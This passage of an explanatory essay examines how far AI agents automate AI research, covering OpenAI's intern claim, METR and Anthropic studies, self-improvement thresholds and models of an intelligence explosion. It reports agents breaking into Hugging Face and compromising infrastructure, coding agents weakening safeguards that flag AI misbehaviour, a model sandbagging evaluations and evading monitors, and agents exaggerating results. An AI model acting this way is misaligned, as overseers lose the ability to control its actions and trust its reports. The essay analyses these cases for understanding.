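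Random assignment rules out one problem with OpenAI's data, which is that people choose which jobs to give to AI. But both groups had an AI model, so the study compares the newer model with the older one, and the speed-up over working without AI could be larger. The study also covers only one task, which has an obvious score. A researcher who optimises scripts 1.8 times as fast won't produce findings 1.8 times as fast unless the rest of the job speeds up too.

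METR has also tried to estimate AI's effect on a whole company, though at Anthropic rather than OpenAI. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal evidence, and according to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Readers can't check this conclusion very well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the redactions and adds that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret the evidence. Even so, an outside organisation reached this conclusion after seeing the evidence, whereas the published conclusion about the intern goal is OpenAI's own.

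### Agents doing alignment research

Alignment was the purpose of OpenAI's 2023 plan, and there is now some evidence that agents can do part of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built agents on Claude Opus 4.8 and had each try to fix one fault in another model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and looked at the scores before trying again. It had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the target model's general ability.

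The researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original score and a perfect one, a measure much like the one in the weak-to-strong experiment. They also asked 28 experienced people to develop methods for the same benchmarks in up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents human ideas as a starting point didn't help.

Chen and colleagues checked whether the agents had only learned to do well on particular tests, as the models in Epoch's experiment tried to do. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison with people is less solid because it sets the agents' best results against what people achieved in a working day at most.

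The bigger limitation is that the researchers deliberately picked faults for which a public benchmark determines whether a fix works. They contrast these with problems such as scalable oversight, where a person would have to judge the work and might miss the errors, and they cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of automating that kind of research. The result therefore supports Carlsmith's optimism about the measurable part of alignment, but leaves open whether agents could do the work that the Superalignment team most wanted from them.

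OpenAI estimates that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. It attributes the increase to new hires, transfers, and the aftermath of a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### How far the intern claim holds

Taken literally, OpenAI's claim is probably true. Its agents carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and they succeed much more often than they did in the spring. Experiments by METR and by Chen and colleagues showed that Anthropic's models are also useful for research with a clear measure of success, which makes OpenAI's account more believable. The frequent interventions are only weak evidence against it, because a human intern who needed one correction in a day's work would be doing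 fine.

The evidence is weakest for the "a few days" part of the definition. Agents' unaided success rate falls from 46% on 2-to-4-hour tasks to 35% on 4-to-8-hour ones, and tasks of several days are presumably harder still. Agents may well complete some of them, which is all the definition requires, but these figures don't show that a researcher could expect an agent to finish a three-day task. As for the 2025 wording, the survey and the empty office hours suggest that agents do speed researchers up. In September, OpenAI didn't quantify the speedup, and said that overall progress would probably not rise as fast as its measures of activity.

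An intern doesn't have to run a whole project, so the failures that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI found are mostly not evidence against the intern claim. They are evidence about the 2028 goal, a system that can deliver larger research projects on its own. Such a system has to notice when an approach is failing and switch to a better one, which the agents in the Kirgis study did not do. The agents left much of their budget unused, so more running time would not have fixed this. Pachocki described the same difficulty in April, saying that a model working for a long time has to judge its own partial progress.

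It also has to report its results honestly, because people will check a smaller share of them. The exaggeration in Epoch's test was fairly easy to catch because there was one method to examine and a known score to compare it with. More seriously, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Supervision needs to be effective for OpenAI's plan, since its September post describes the future AI researcher as working "under human supervision".

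None of this rules out meeting the March 2028 goal. Unaided success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months, and Owen and Bye think recent models do far better on their test than models would have done a year earlier. But these success rates are for tasks that a person has already chosen and defined, and a system that runs its own projects would have to do much of the choosing and defining itself. OpenAI's September data show only that planning was a tiny part of what its agents did.

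## What an automated AI researcher would mean for the speed of AI progress

OpenAI expects AI to do more and more of the work of improving AI. Pachocki wrote in his September 2026 essay *An Alien Mind* that internal results led him to strongly expect that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He thought the next few years would probably bring jumps in ability at least as big as the recent ones, and that AI systems would increasingly drive their own development. He gave no date and didn't describe the internal results. Progress at the current speed also wouldn't require each advance to come sooner than the last.

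Even so, he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the field had shared safety standards. Chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main bet for checking its models, is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing any reasoning down.

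OpenAI's tests support him. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without triggering the monitors, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. In most of these cases, people had told it to evade monitoring, and OpenAI found it better aligned overall than its predecessor. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that the next version was even better at evading such monitoring in some tests.

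Pachocki expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress. An automated researcher might therefore work very fast but still have to wait for people to establish that it is safe to continue. He thinks people's future need for defence against other AIs is a strong argument for training smarter models quickly. He doesn't think this excuses recklessness, and he wants safety standards that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

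### OpenAI's thresholds for self-improvement

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the abilities the company considers most dangerous and the safeguards each one requires. It has two thresholds for AI self-improvement.

A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then meet a higher standard of security. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman AI research scientist or by a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

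OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026 and rated it High for AI self-improvement, while the companion model GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of that rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating, ten weeks after the company said it had an automated research intern. The intern could come first because it only has to be able to do certain tasks, whereas the High threshold concerns how much a model helps the whole research staff.

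The speed test for Critical only works in hindsight. If progress ran at five times the 2024 rate for four months before OpenAI was sure, AI would already have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate. The other test could give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never defines "superhuman", although AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also points out that outside organisations had evaluated GPT-5.5 for biological and cybersecurity risks, but none had evaluated it for self-improvement. OpenAI therefore decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold that would require it to stop.

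### Pauses and proposed limits

OpenAI has interrupted its work several times. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service used for training and then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework. The two-week pause did not stop all research, and OpenAI says some work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed paused.

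On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that over the following week, the reinforcement learning workloads it analysed used 59.2% less GPU capacity on Astra-class models and 17.2% more on other models. The increase offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the workloads' total GPU use fell by only about 2%.

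This was one week at one company, but it shows why pausing a single model slows that model more than it slows research.

OpenAI concluded that compute held back by new controls will naturally go to other research, so debates about the pace of AI should also cover how that compute is used. It thinks companies should have to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. The safety standards Pachocki wants would go further, because they would apply to continued development in general rather than to a single model.

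### How the feedback loop works

Leike calculated in 2023 that partial automation can speed up research only so much. If AI makes 80% of the work instant, research goes at most five times faster. OpenAI's Critical threshold also uses a fivefold speedup.

The ceiling disappears once AI does all the research. Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research nonprofit, have modelled what could happen then if the number of chips stays the same and only the software improves. Doubling the software's efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on its chips, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling takes more research than the one before, because the easiest improvements come first.

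The result depends on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. To double efficiency once, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it. Dividing one by the other gives the time it takes compared with the last doubling:

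2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Each doubling takes | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1 | As long as the last | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |

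Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The acceleration in the top row couldn't continue forever, because software efficiency must have some limit and r would probably fall as researchers approached it. Progress in the bottom row could still be fast at first. Full automation could make the first doubling much shorter than 12 months, and AI might advance a long way before the slowdown mattered.

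### What limited compute changes

The model assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done, but in practice they also need compute for experiments. If chips are scarce, doubling the researchers might make research only 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) / 1.4 times as long as the last. With r = 2, that ratio is about 1, so progress is steady, whereas without the chip shortage it would have been explosive.

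*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee at a company and thought 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much labour, while its compute kept growing at the usual rate. The researchers estimated that progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster. Most said the main constraint would be the time it takes to run experiments.

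The interviewees disagreed about how much more progress better thinking could get from the same compute. Automated researchers could remove subtle bugs, stop hopeless experiments early and test many more ideas at small scale. But some methods only work at large scale. One interviewee gave the example of RLHF, which works with GPT-3 but may not improve GPT-2. A lab that tested it only on GPT-2 might have dropped it.

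These are guesses from five people in March 2024, and the interviewers thought their sample leaned towards people who expect fast progress. The guesses also vary widely, with ten years of progress taking five years by the slowest and six months by the fastest.

Pachocki partly supports the idea that compute is the constraint. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made on the way to bigger computers, and says that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If he is right, automated researchers with plenty of ideas but no extra chips may achieve less than the simple model predicts. He also expects AI to improve hardware, which would ease the constraint, though new chips take longer to make and install than new software.

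### Whether progress is already speeding up

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that the loop of AI helping to improve AI would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If every improvement led to further improvements worth a fifth as much, for example, a gain of 100 points would lead to 20 more, then 4, and the total would level off at 125. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he still expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies.

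Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing. He also cites OpenAI's data as a sign that the feedback loop is weak. This is reasonable, because agents' running time and spending rose much faster than any demonstrated rise in research output. But people were still choosing the projects and stepping in when agents got stuck. If most of the gain comes when the last human tasks disappear, estimates based on data from before that point may be too low.

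Naam also sees no signs of runaway acceleration so far. In October, METR tentatively concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. This is some evidence of a speed-up, but even if correct, it doesn't refute Naam, because runaway acceleration would require the pace to keep increasing rather than double once and level off.

OpenAI wrote in September that many of its staff had the impression that agents were meaningfully accelerating research. It expected the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and thought compute might matter more as other bottlenecks shrank. Research approaching Leike's ceiling would look like this, with large gains on some tasks and smaller gains overall.

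The host of Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, is agnostic about an explosion and unsure how much it matters in practice, arguing that AI is improving so fast that the systems of 2040 will look godlike either way. But the speed matters for safety, and OpenAI warns in its framework that a major acceleration could bring new abilities and risks faster than the company's current oversight could identify and handle them.

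### Forecasts, and what the disagreement is about

METR's 2025 pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, helps separate disagreements about what AI will be able to do from disagreements about what would follow. METR asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, about a threefold acceleration, meaning as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as in the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress in "effective compute", which combines more compute with better algorithms. For example, training a model with twice the compute and algorithms twice as efficient is a fourfold increase.

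The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups were asked to suppose that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18% and the experts' to 20.5%. Most of the gap between the groups therefore came from disagreement about whether AI would be able to do such projects. Supposing instead that AI beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference, because many respondents already expected that by 2027.

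The two groups also disagreed on other questions, even when they accepted the same facts. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The groups also disagreed about how such an acceleration would affect the world. The experts' median probability for each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, was over 18%, while superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed the acceleration would happen, but a gap remained. The groups were small, and Naam himself notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

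The dispute between Naam and those who expect an explosion is similar. They could settle part of it by measuring whether progress is accelerating and how much of the work AI does. They would still have to agree on r and on how much research AI could do without more chips. Current data can't settle either question for a research process without people.

Researchers' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company researchers may be better informed because they see unreleased models and internal results, but they may also be influenced by colleagues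 who expect fast progress. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep more of their best research systems for internal use, which could make progress harder for outsiders to judge.
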